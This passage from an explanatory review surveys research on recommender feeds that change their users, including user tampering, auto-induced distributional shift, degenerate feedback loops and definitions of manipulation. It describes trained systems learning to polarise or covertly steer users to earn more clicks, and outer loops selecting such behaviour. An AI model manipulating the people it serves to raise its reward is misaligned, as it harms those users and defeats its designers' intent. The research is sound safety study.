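Shortening the horizon does not prevent all harmful influence, because some of it increases reward only in the short run. Clickbait gets a click today but loses some of the user's trust in the feed, and training would account for that loss only with a longer horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Wang and colleagues likewise warn that optimising only immediate engagement could hurt long-term value for users. A platform can therefore have respectable reasons to adopt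 the kind of training that makes the worked example possible.

### The path through preferences

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find out whether a system could gain by changing a particular thing. Each diagram has a square for each decision, a diamond for each quantity the system is trained to raise (its "utility"), and a circle for everything else. An arrow means that the first node affects the second, and an arrow into a decision marks information available when the system makes that decision.

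*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used these diagrams to define an *instrumental control incentive*. A system has this incentive on a variable *X* if, under every optimal policy, a decision could change the expected utility through its effect on *X* alone. The paper proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the utility. Its diagram of a feed has such a chain, which runs from the posts the system shows, through the user's opinions, to her clicks.

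The test doesn't measure the size of the incentive, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. In the worked example, the arrows are the same for 10 slots as for 30, though changing the user increases the reward only in the longer feed. The test also can't establish intent. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a chain, but many outcomes on the chain may be unintended.

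Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) built a more detailed diagram for feeds in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The state records how the user responded to recent recommendations, and the reward comes from comparing successive states, for instance by counting a new click. They argue that a diagram with only states, actions and rewards leaves out something important, the reasons behind a user's clicks. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, might each have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The system has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

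They therefore add a variable, θ, for the user's hidden preferences at every step. A recommendation can change θ, and θ affects how the user responds to the next recommendation. A recommendation can therefore earn a click directly, which is what the designers want, or it can change the user's preferences so that a later recommendation earns the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the use of this indirect route *user tampering*, and they define it in two stages.

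User tampering is *learnable* if, at some step, the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden preferences. That is, its recommendations can change those preferences, and the change can raise its expected reward. Even then, the system may never learn to tamper.

A system *exploits* user tampering if its learned policy differs from the one it would have learned had recommendations not affected later preferences. Formally, π(*s*) ≠ π′(*s*) for some state *s*, where π is the actual policy and π′ is the policy the same training would have produced without that effect. In the worked example, the best policy over 30 slots exploits tampering because it begins with seven or eight opposing posts, while π′ shows aligned posts throughout.

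The second definition usefully separates influence that shapes the policy from influence that is only a side effect. A feed that changed its users but would have shown them the same posts even if their preferences had been fixed does not exploit tampering. However, nobody can train a live feed on people whose preferences never respond to what they see, so researchers can apply the test directly only in simulation. The definition also applies whether or not the change was bad, so it would include a feed that showed a dull introductory lecture because it made people enjoy the rest of the course.

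### Why this is not reward tampering

AI safety researchers had already named a similar problem, reward-function tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it to get a high score without doing what its designers intended. Feeds can look like an example, because a user who clicks seems to be scoring the system.

Kasirzadeh and Evans describe user tampering as "transition tampering", not as a change to the reward function. A feed's reward function, such as one point per click, stays the same however much the user changes, but the probability that she clicks does not. In a Markov decision process, the transition function describes how the environment responds to each action, and the user is part of that environment.

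The difference affects which remedies are available. The standard model of reward-function tampering assumes a correct set of reward parameters that the system's actions don't change. The system holds an estimate of those parameters, which it might corrupt. Several proposed solutions prevent the system from gaining by corrupting the estimate, but they require that the true parameters don't directly affect the states it observes next. A feed cannot meet this condition, because its state consists of reactions that depend on the user's preferences. If the designers removed those reactions from the state, the system could no longer learn which recommendations work. The system's actions also change the user's preferences, so those preferences don't provide a fixed, correct target.

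One remedy that might apply to recommender feeds is to build an explicit model of what the user wants and reward the system for the clicks that model predicts, instead of the clicks the system actually gets. Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that this is ready for use, because an old model would serve a user poorly if she had since become interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the feed.

### The Kasirzadeh–Evans simulation

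To find out whether a standard algorithm would learn to tamper, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations in a row. Each time, it chooses a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source and earns one point if the user clicks. Its input includes the number of posts shown and clicked from each source, but not the user's preferences. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start.

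Training used five kinds of simulated user, chosen at random for each run of 30. They begin with these probabilities of clicking on a post from each source:

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

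Whenever a left-wing user receives a right-wing post, the simulation multiplies her probability of clicking on left-wing posts by a random "polarization factor" with an average above 1. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. No click probability can rise above 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

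The recommender used the original form of Q-learning, without a neural network like the one in Facebook's notification system. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose this version because in theory it converges on the best policy. A deep Q-learning system, which is closer to industrial practice, might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering would have produced more reward.

After training, the researchers ran the learned policy 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it went through three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the run, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the user's responses revealed their type. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, which few of these users clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which now got more clicks. With right-wing users, it followed the same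 pattern with left and right reversed.

The centrist was the exception because the polarising rule applied only to left-wing and right-wing users. Showing her posts she disliked would have gained nothing, so the recommendations followed her initial preferences. This suggests that the policy depended on the user's type. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not used in training, including an "extremely left" one who began at 0.5 for left-wing posts and 0.05 for the others.

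The simulation shows that an ordinary algorithm can find this strategy from clicks alone, without being given a political goal or told that opposing posts polarise people. But the polarising effect was an assumption, and its size largely determines the result. The paper requires the average factor to exceed 1 and gives no value for it. For the strong-left user, an opposing post reduces expected clicks by 0.3, and at most 29 posts can follow it. By the arithmetic of the worked example, it therefore raises the expected total only if the average factor is above about 1.026. If the factor were always 1.1, seven opposing posts would lift her to the cap of 0.75, and the expected total for a recommender that already knew her type would rise from 12 to about 18.

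Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that chose sources at random for the first ten posts, then always used the source with the highest average reward so far. The baseline earned similar total rewards. They found this worrying, because training kept producing the tampering policy even though a safer one would have done about as well. The comparison can also be read as reassuring, since a company that ruled out tampering would lose few clicks.

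The random baseline also polarised people a little, though, and benefited from it, because about a third of its posts would oppose a left-wing or right-wing user. A better test would retrain the same algorithm with the polarising effect switched off, as the definition of exploited tampering requires. The retrained recommender would almost certainly not keep showing users posts they are known to dislike, because it would gain nothing by doing so. Comparing it with the original would also reveal how many extra clicks the tampering earned.

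### Would the effect be swamped?

Russell claims that feeds already change people to make them more predictable. In an early objection posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would be hidden by random noise and by the much larger gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

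We can test the part about immediate gains on the worked example by reducing the effect of an opposing post from 0.02 to 0.005 and leaving everything else unchanged. Showing the post still loses 0.3 of a click, but it now takes 60 later slots to make up for that instead of 15. Over 30 slots, showing one opposing post lowers the expected total from 12 clicks to 11.845, and showing more lowers it further, so a learner that planned perfectly over the whole feed would behave the same way as a myopic one.

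Sixty slots is not many, since X shows about 35 posts at a time. But the training would have to credit a post with clicks that far ahead, and the change in the user would have to last. If the effect of 0.02 faded by a tenth with each later post, an opposing post would add at most 0.2 of a click in total, and no horizon would be long enough to make it worthwhile.

The noise is a smaller obstacle, at least for a large company. With the original numbers, the feed that starts with seven opposing posts earns 1.12 more clicks than the one that starts with none, while the total for a single run typically varies by two or three clicks. A little over 40 runs of each feed would make the difference twice its standard error. Detecting the gain of 0.28 from a single opposing post would take about 730 runs of each. Real users vary far more than these runs do, but a platform has millions of them. Working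 out which of many earlier posts caused a later click is harder for an algorithm.

zdgroff also distinguished changing preferences from giving information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may click on its next ten videos, and a system can profit by introducing her to it, although she may have wanted such videos all along. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so their definition doesn't separate the two cases. Pinterest's data on new interests could not separate them either.

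The objection is weaker if the posts that change people are also the ones they click on. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) models users who drift towards whatever they see, the opposite of the backlash in the Kasirzadeh–Evans simulation. A number between 0 and 1 represents each user's opinion, and the feed shows posts that match it. Users who start slightly above 0.5 move towards 1, and the rest move towards 0. More varied recommendations reduce both polarisation and engagement. The feed loses no clicks by polarising these users, so it doesn't need a long horizon to make up for a loss. By the definition above, it doesn't exploit tampering either, since it would show a user with a given opinion the same post whether or not the post affected her.

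### Path-specific objectives

Designers could try to remove the reward that a recommender gets by changing users' preferences. Everitt and colleagues proposed a simple way to do this, the reward for predicted clicks described above. If a separately trained model predicts clicks from the user's original preferences, changing those preferences has no effect on the reward.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this into a general method. The designers first mark part of the environment as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do damage by deliberately acting on it. Political beliefs are one of the paper's examples. The system then evaluates each action by the reward that would follow if the action had all its usual effects except those on the delicate part, which instead takes the values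 it would have had under some default action.

In the worked example, the method holds the probability of an aligned click at 0.4 during scoring, whatever the feed has shown. The expected total for *k* opposing posts becomes 0.1*k* + 0.4(30 − *k*) = 12 − 0.3*k*, which is highest when *k* is 0. This removes the incentive to show opposing posts, although they would still harden her views if she saw them.

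A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives another example. A feed suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves as soon as she declines one. She accepts each cat post with probability 0.5. She accepts the first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it changes her taste, and she then accepts every later panda post. Five panda posts earn 2 clicks on average and five cat posts earn 0.97, so an ordinary click-maximising system shows pandas. A system that ignores the change in her taste estimates only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it shows cats.

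A system trained this way can still respond to changes it did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push that person into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long one, because it is scored as if the person stays put. If the person ends up in the river anyway, for example after a random move by the agent, it takes the short path. A feed trained this way could likewise follow a user's new interest without earning credit for creating it.

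The score is hard to calculate. A company can observe what a user clicks on after a post has changed her, or what she clicks on if she never sees the post, but not what she would click on if she saw the post and stayed the same. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantity their method needs. A simulation can supply it, but only if the simulated users respond as real ones would. The researchers suggest three ways to approximate how preferences would have developed without the system's influence: simulate a default policy that the designers trust, assume a rule for natural change, or freeze the preferences at their current value. Each still requires measuring preferences, which a company can observe only through behaviour.

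Past clicks are a risky source for such a measurement. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that if engineers train the model of the user on ordinary click data, its predictions already include the effects of earlier recommendations. A change in how people respond to recommendations would then change the predictions and, in turn, the policy, so the incentive could return even though the diagram shows no path for it. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on diagram-based analysis in general, including that of Kasirzadeh and Evans and of Farquhar and colleagues. It considers such analysis reliable only when nothing except the decisions adapts to how other parts of the system work. Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem and suggested training the model on posts offered one at a time. The commenter with the panda example replied that one post per user would leave very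 little training data.

Armstrong and Gorman found another way for the incentive to survive. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player against a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player learns how to use a mace by watching the opponent, but also loses, overrates the mace and buys one. Suppose the designers make the system ignore any change in how highly the player rates the weapons. The new skill and the new opinion always appear together in the system's data, so the system can attribute the purchase to the skill, which it is still allowed to count, and keep choosing the same opponent. A feed has the same problem whenever a post both informs and persuades.

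Even with a perfect calculation, someone would have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, and that is a question of values. Carroll and colleagues also object to judging a system by how people's preferences would have developed without it, because doing so means giving up on helping people develop better ones. That standard doesn't rule out bad influence either. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man wants most of all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that scored everything by his present ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Some researchers would limit the change itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), for example, proposes an "influence budget" that caps how far a system may move someone's preferences compared with a baseline policy.

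Farquhar and colleagues say their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. In the Kasirzadeh–Evans simulation, a path-specific objective should prevent most of the polarisation, because it removes the reason to show people posts they dislike. In the model from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, the same objective would make no difference, because the posts that polarise users are the ones they already want to click on.

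Their own experiment with a simulated feed falls between these cases. It had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still drifted, because an accurate recommender kept showing users the same topics. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

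## How a feed can change its users without planning ahead

A myopic recommender can change its users even though it doesn't give up clicks now for a more profitable user later. Russell's argument seems not to apply to such a system, but people may still grow to like whatever they keep seeing, or a slower process around the system may select the versions that change people most.

### Who uses the feed, and what they like

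Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, gave the name "auto-induced distributional shift" to a change that a system's outputs cause in its own input data. A feed's input data come from its users and can shift in two ways.

In covariate shift, the mix of users changes. A feed full of inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away without changing anyone's mind. In concept shift, the same people come to like different things. Krueger and colleagues cite research on the illusory truth effect, in which people find a false story more believable when they see it again.

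Either shift can improve a recommender's score. Suppose it predicts clicks with 80% accuracy for half its users and 50% accuracy for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 65%. If half of the less predictable users leave, overall accuracy rises to 70% without any change to the model.

Such shifts are not always bad. When a collision alarm works, drivers brake and the crashes it predicts don't happen. This changes the alarm's own data in the way its designers wanted.

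### Hidden and revealed incentives

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score. The incentive is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if it would not. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

A machine-learning model would score better if it memorised the answers to its final test, but engineers hide this incentive by keeping the test data away from the model. Myopic training similarly hides the incentive to drive away unpredictable users, because the learner gets no credit for who comes back tomorrow.

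A system may still not pursue a revealed incentive if the behaviour is too hard to learn or other gains are larger. zdgroff objects on these grounds that the gain from changing people would be swamped. Causal influence diagrams can show that an incentive is present, but not whether a particular training method hides it.

### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two very small problems, which they call unit tests, to find out which methods keep the incentive hidden. In each, a learner can raise its score either as intended or by changing its own future inputs, and it fails if it changes those inputs.

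In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best forecast for each is zero. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Because the score is based on squared error, a forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes all uncertainty about the first number a step later. A myopic learner should never make such a forecast, because it considers only the current error.

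The second test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and costs a full point at the next step. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. With γ at 0 the learner should defect, and defecting passes the test. (Cooperation sounds like the virtuous choice, but here it corresponds to a feed that gives up clicks now to get a more profitable user later.)

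Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, a slower outer loop that selects among many learners running side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. Learners trained this way often failed, especially in large populations with short intervals, even though each learner's own training was still myopic and the scoring method was unchanged.

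One reason is that learners are selected by their score at the end of an interval, which depends on what they did earlier in it. But learners failed even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also reflects a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, so it is receiving the better rewards that follow cooperation.

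They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that learned from the total reward over each interval, learners failed only if the interval was longer than one step. To isolate the correlation, they used Q-learning with γ set to 0 and no outer loop. This learner averages the rewards that have followed each move. It often defects just after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates just after cooperating, which earns 0, so cooperation can look as good as defection.

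In three of the paper's first five Q-learning runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Over the full set, 10 of 30 runs failed. The researchers had given the learner one artificial memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and set its previous move to cooperation. Without that kind of start, it always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it is weak evidence that ordinary recommenders fail in this way.

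The proposed remedy, *context swapping*, moves the learners among parallel copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy has left before the benefit arrives, so the next learner collects it. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and none of the Q-learning runs ended up mostly cooperating. It worked less well with ten learners and one-step intervals, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

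### The simulated news feed

A later experiment in the same paper used population-based training on a toy news feed with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, a small neural network chooses the top article, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. The simulation then makes users of her type more or less likely to return, depending on how much they like the top article, and always slightly increases their interest in that type of article.

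The researchers trained 20 learners at a time, each with its own copy of the user population, and ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without. Every ten steps, the outer loop selected learners by how accurately they predicted clicks. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users and their interests both shifted faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up almost the whole audience.

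A more accurate recommender might shift its users more anyway, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Learners trained with the outer loop caused more shift than the others above 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests that only fairly strong learners can use the revealed incentive.

This simulation's users are designed to change with or without the outer loop, so the simulation can only show whether selection makes the change larger. The result also held only when the mix of users started out roughly even and changed faster than their interests did. Context swapping left the shift under population-based training about the same and mainly slowed the learning of recommenders that had no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this setting because the copies of the user population grow different, so the best articles for one are no longer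 the best for another.

### Show, click, show more

A feed can also change its users when no incentive to do so is present at all. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, gave each user a number μ for her interest in each item or topic. The chance that she clicks when the feed shows it is

1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

If she clicks, μ rises by a fixed amount δ. If she doesn't, μ falls by δ.

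Suppose δ is 0.2, and a user starts with an interest of 0.2 in sailing and 0 in chess. The feed always shows the topic she is more likely to click on. One possible run goes like this:

| Step | Topic shown | Interest before | Chance of a click | Reaction | Interest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sailing | 0.2 | 55% | Click | 0.4 |
| 2 | Sailing | 0.4 | 60% | Click | 0.6 |
| 3 | Sailing | 0.6 | 65% | No click | 0.4 |
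| 4 | Sailing | 0.4 | 60% | Click | 0.6 |
| 5 | Sailing | 0.6 | 65% | Click | 0.8 |

The feed made the best immediate choice every time and never showed chess, yet her slight preference for sailing has become a clear one, with a 69% chance of a click. Had she ignored the first two sailing posts, her interest in sailing would have dropped to −0.2 and the feed would have switched to chess. Her interest also grows faster as it rises. Each showing raises it by 0.02 on average when the chance of a click is 55%, and by 0.15 when it is 88%.

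Jiang and colleagues proved that under a rule like this, interest in anything the feed keeps showing eventually rises or falls without limit, which they call *degeneracy*. They then simulated five recommenders, each choosing 5 of 100 items at every step for 5,000 steps. Interests shifted fastest by far under the recommender that always picked the items with the strongest reinforcing effect, a strategy that also maximises long-term clicks. Next came a recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly and served the top five items, followed by two bandit algorithms. Random recommendations also shifted interests, but slowly.

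In this model, a recommender that does not plan ahead still changes its users, but more slowly than one that does, and the change is faster when the recommender knows the user better. Continual random exploration and a steadily growing supply of new items slowed the change most. However, adding a little randomness to the well-informed recommender sped up the change, because it helped the recommender find the items that reinforced interest fastest.

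The result depends heavily on how people react. In a simpler version of the model, interest can return to a resting level after each showing. If it does, it never drifts without limit, whatever the feed shows. People also get bored. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interest directly, which makes it hard to find out which rule describes real users.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reached a similar conclusion with a model that has no clicks. They represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1. Her liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, from −1 to 1. An item she likes pulls her arrow towards it, and an item she dislikes pushes it away:

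new preferences ∝ *p* + η(*p*·*q*)*q*

Here *p* is the user, *q* is the item, η sets how impressionable she is, and ∝ means that the model rescales the result to length 1. If η = 0.5 and her liking for an item starts at a moderate 0.5, showing it to her four times raises her liking successively to 0.65, 0.79, 0.89 and 0.95.

In this model, almost any item a user mildly likes would end up with a rating near 1, so a feed needs very little skill to get high ratings. Rising ratings are therefore weak evidence that a recommender has learned what someone wants. If the feed shows each user the closest available item, users' preferences converge on those items and the differences between users disappear. Dean and Morgenstern call this *mode collapse*.

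A feed can hold a user's preferences roughly still by drawing at random from several items whose pulls on those preferences balance around their starting point. This requires a varied catalogue, a good estimate of the user's initial preferences, and a user who becomes less impressionable over time. The same calculation works for other target points that the catalogue can reach, so an operator could also use it to steer users deliberately.

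Real recommenders have to learn what users like while those preferences are changing. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) analysed a contextual bandit that treats preferences as fixed, even though users drift towards whatever it recommends. Under some conditions, it still learned their preferences correctly. But the more it exploited what it had learned instead of exploring, the more it could polarise users.

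### A/B testing as an outer loop

Companies usually keep changing a recommender after it is trained. In an A/B test, engineers give random groups of users different versions of the feed, compare the groups' behaviour, and start the next test from the better version. Repeating these tests resembles population-based training. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) argues that choosing which recommender to deploy is implicitly choosing how users will change. If one version gains engagement by changing users during the test, engineers may keep it without knowing why it did better.

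The resemblance has limits. Population-based training copies everything a learner has learned and selects many times within a single run. Krueger and colleagues note that this gives it more control than most outer loops, including those that only adjust settings. A team of engineers compares far fewer versions and usually has a reason for each.

But companies have been automating the process. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) describes how Facebook tuned six parameters of a ranking system through live A/B tests, using a statistical model to choose new settings to try. *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems* (2024) describes the general method, in which each new setting gets its own A/B test and the goal is to maximise the measured effect.

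YouTube's version goes much further. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that rewrite parts of the ranking model, including the reward it learns from. One agent proposes changes and scores them on logged data. Another chooses which changes to test live and which tests to stop, using "north star" business metrics that take days or weeks to measure. Several of the agents' changes have gone into production. The ranking model itself uses reinforcement learning with a reward built from a user's session, so YouTube now has a model that optimises over multiple steps and agents that automatically adjust it to improve results over a longer period.

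Kuaishou has a similar system. According to *AgentX* (2026), its agents turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks and raised the time users spent in the app by 0.561%. That gain could come from better matching, changes in the users, or both, and the total doesn't show which. *AutoLR* (2026) lists several other industrial systems of this kind, including one in which successful candidates become the baseline for later rounds, much as in population-based training.

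### What a test would have to pick up

Whether such selection favours versions that change users depends on the length of the test, the metric and the size of the effect. As an invented example, suppose the current feed gets 100 clicks per user per day. A new version gets 99 on the first day because it shows some less appealing posts, but those posts gradually change people, and the figure rises by 0.1 each day.

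| Length of test | Average difference in daily clicks | Difference on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.70 | −0.4 |
| 14 days | −0.35 | +0.3 |
| 28 days | +0.35 | +1.7 |

Engineers who compare average clicks would reject the new version after one or two weeks and adopt it after four. If they looked only at the last day, they would adopt it after two weeks. Kuaishou's one-week test of OneRec would have been too short on either measure.

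The effect also has to be large enough to detect despite the variation between users. If the standard deviation of clicks between users is as large as the mean, reliably detecting a difference of 0.35% takes about 1.3 million users in each group, and detecting a difference a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. The largest platforms can easily run the first test, but the second would need most of the users of a very large app.

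Short tests therefore give some protection against versions that lose engagement before they gain it, but not against the loop in Jiang and colleagues' model, where a narrower feed can raise clicks almost from the start.

Short tests can also favour a version that harms the platform by changing who stays. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, modelled a service with two groups of users. A new algorithm raises recommendation quality from 0.25 to about 0.44 for one group and lowers it from 0.75 to about 0.70 for the other. A one-period test, run on the audience that the old algorithm had built up, shows better average quality and fewer people leaving. But the second group is larger and shrinks slowly, and by about the seventh period the service has fewer users than before.

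The metric matters here too, because an average over active users leaves out everyone who has quit. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value* (Simionato, Tonon et al., 2026) simulates a streaming service that adds advertisements between streams. Ad clicks per active user rose in the first week and later returned almost to normal, so the change looked harmless. But it had driven users away, and after accounting for them, the service could expect fewer clicks in total. A metric based on averages can therefore reward the first form of auto-induced shift, in which less profitable users leave.

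Testing is also difficult because the recommender keeps learning during and after a test. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) used a field experiment to track a recommender that had learned from a temporary campaign. They argue that standard short tests miss what happens as users and the system adapt to each other.

Companies can design tests to measure how a feed changes its users. Simionato and colleagues describe one that compares people who have had a new version for some time with people who have just started to receive it. Both groups see the same version on the same day, so a difference in their behaviour points to an effect of earlier exposure. A related safeguard, suggested by context swapping, is to judge each version only on people it hasn't had time to change. But this would also hide any lasting benefit, such as greater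 trust in the feed.

Google has measured such changes in search advertising. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied how people's general tendency to click on ads changes over time. Their paper *Focus on the Long-Term* reports that this tendency depends on the quality of the ads people have already seen or clicked, and it uses short-term measurements to predict the long-term change. A company that chose between versions using such predictions would lengthen the horizon of its outer loop without running longer tests. At Google, this favoured better ads. In a feed, it would favour whatever makes people click more later, which could be well-earned trust in the recommendations or a new grievance.

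## Telling manipulation from ordinary influence

All feeds influence people, since even random recommendations shifted users' interests in the simulations described above. The worry about feeds therefore depends on distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable change, which has proved hard.

### Four criteria

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed earlier definitions of manipulation, many of them written about people, and found that the definitions draw on four ideas: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They set aside Chollet's case, in which operators deliberately use AI to manipulate others, and asked when a system might learn to manipulate without anyone at the company wanting it to.

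A system has an *incentive* to change someone if the change raises its reward in training. The causal influence diagrams described earlier can detect an incentive, but the system may never act on it. A system could also manipulate someone without an incentive, since an untrained network that picked posts arbitrarily might, by a very unlikely coincidence, pick the same ones a skilled manipulator would.

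A system has *intent* in this sense, whether or not it is conscious, if its behaviour makes sense as the product of planning towards some objective. This criterion separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a harmful post that a feed shows once while exploring. One definition adapted from criminal law requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. Foresight is the hardest of these to establish, because a recommender's network contains no readable forecast of the user's mind. Another approach is to change how the world responds to the system and see whether its behaviour adapts. This resembles the Kasirzadeh–Evans test for exploited tampering and is just as hard to apply to a live feed.

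A system acts *covertly* to the degree that a person is unaware of how it is trying to change her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues call the influence persuasion if she knows about it and accepts it, and coercion if she knows but doesn't accept it. Most feeds probably count as covert, because few users understand how ranking works. But it is unclear what a user would have to know: that a system chose the posts, what its training rewarded, or why it picked a particular post. Asking her is unreliable, since she may be wrong about the system, and the question itself may prompt her to report an influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which proposes definitions of manipulation for European law, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but notes that relying on it sometimes backfires.

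*Harm* is why the other three matter. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite one definition under which an action harms a person if she would, on balance, have been better off without it. Applying this to a feed requires estimating what would have happened without the feed and judging which outcome is better for her.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a feed shows a woman a clip of a chess game. She watches it, the feed shows her more, and a year later she plays every evening and is glad she does. If training counted her later viewing, the system had an incentive to create the interest, and Pinterest's reward for engagement with unfamiliar kinds of image would credit such a change directly. If the policy would have shown her fewer beginners' clips had her tastes been fixed, the system also meets the behavioural test for intent. She knew nothing about this, so the influence was covert, and only the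 lack of harm keeps it from counting as manipulation.

Some researchers would drop harm from the definition of manipulation and treat all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll, Chan and colleagues reply that a program that chooses maths exercises would be useless if it did not change its students, and that a person can meaningfully ask a feed to get her to learn more maths. The chess player made no such request, but she seems to have little reason to object.

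Now suppose the feed shows her posts about rents, and a year later her views on landlords have hardened. If the feed hardened them by provoking a backlash, as in the Kasirzadeh–Evans simulation, it meets the criteria of incentive, intent and covertness. But a myopic feed that always picks the most clickable post could leave her with much the same views without any plan to change her, and she could not tell which had happened. Under a definition that requires intent, only the first feed would be manipulative.

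That result looks odd from her point of view, but it can be avoided. Marcia Baron argues that human manipulators need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. It is enough that they pursue some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. On that view, a company that knew its ranking hardened people's opinions and kept using it anyway could meet the criterion, even if its software did no planning.

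It is no easier here to tell whether the feed harmed her. She may say that she finally understands the housing market, and people who share her new views will agree. If her friends and newspapers would have hardened her views anyway, the feed did not leave her worse off by the definition above.

The last case is a man who watches short videos until one in the morning and regrets it the next day. His watching certainly serves the feed's objective. But if he was always prone to this, the feed exploits a weakness without changing him, so a criterion about the incentive to *change* users may not apply. A model that scores one video at a time also doesn't plan beyond that video. The influence isn't very covert either, since he knows roughly what the app does to him and has tried to set a timer. The scheme above would classify influence that he knows about and doesn't accept as coercion, but coercion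 normally means leaving someone only one acceptable option, and he can close the app.

His case therefore fits the definition of manipulation least well of the three, although its harm is the least disputed because he reports it himself. The four criteria are useful questions to ask about a feed, but a definition that required all four would exclude him, and without the harm criterion it would include the chess player.

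### Measuring change against safe shifts

Another approach is to list some changes in users' preferences that seem fairly harmless and measure how far the changes a feed causes depart from them. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had proposed this a year earlier in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They call the trusted changes "safe shifts" and want companies to make the comparison before releasing a new recommender.

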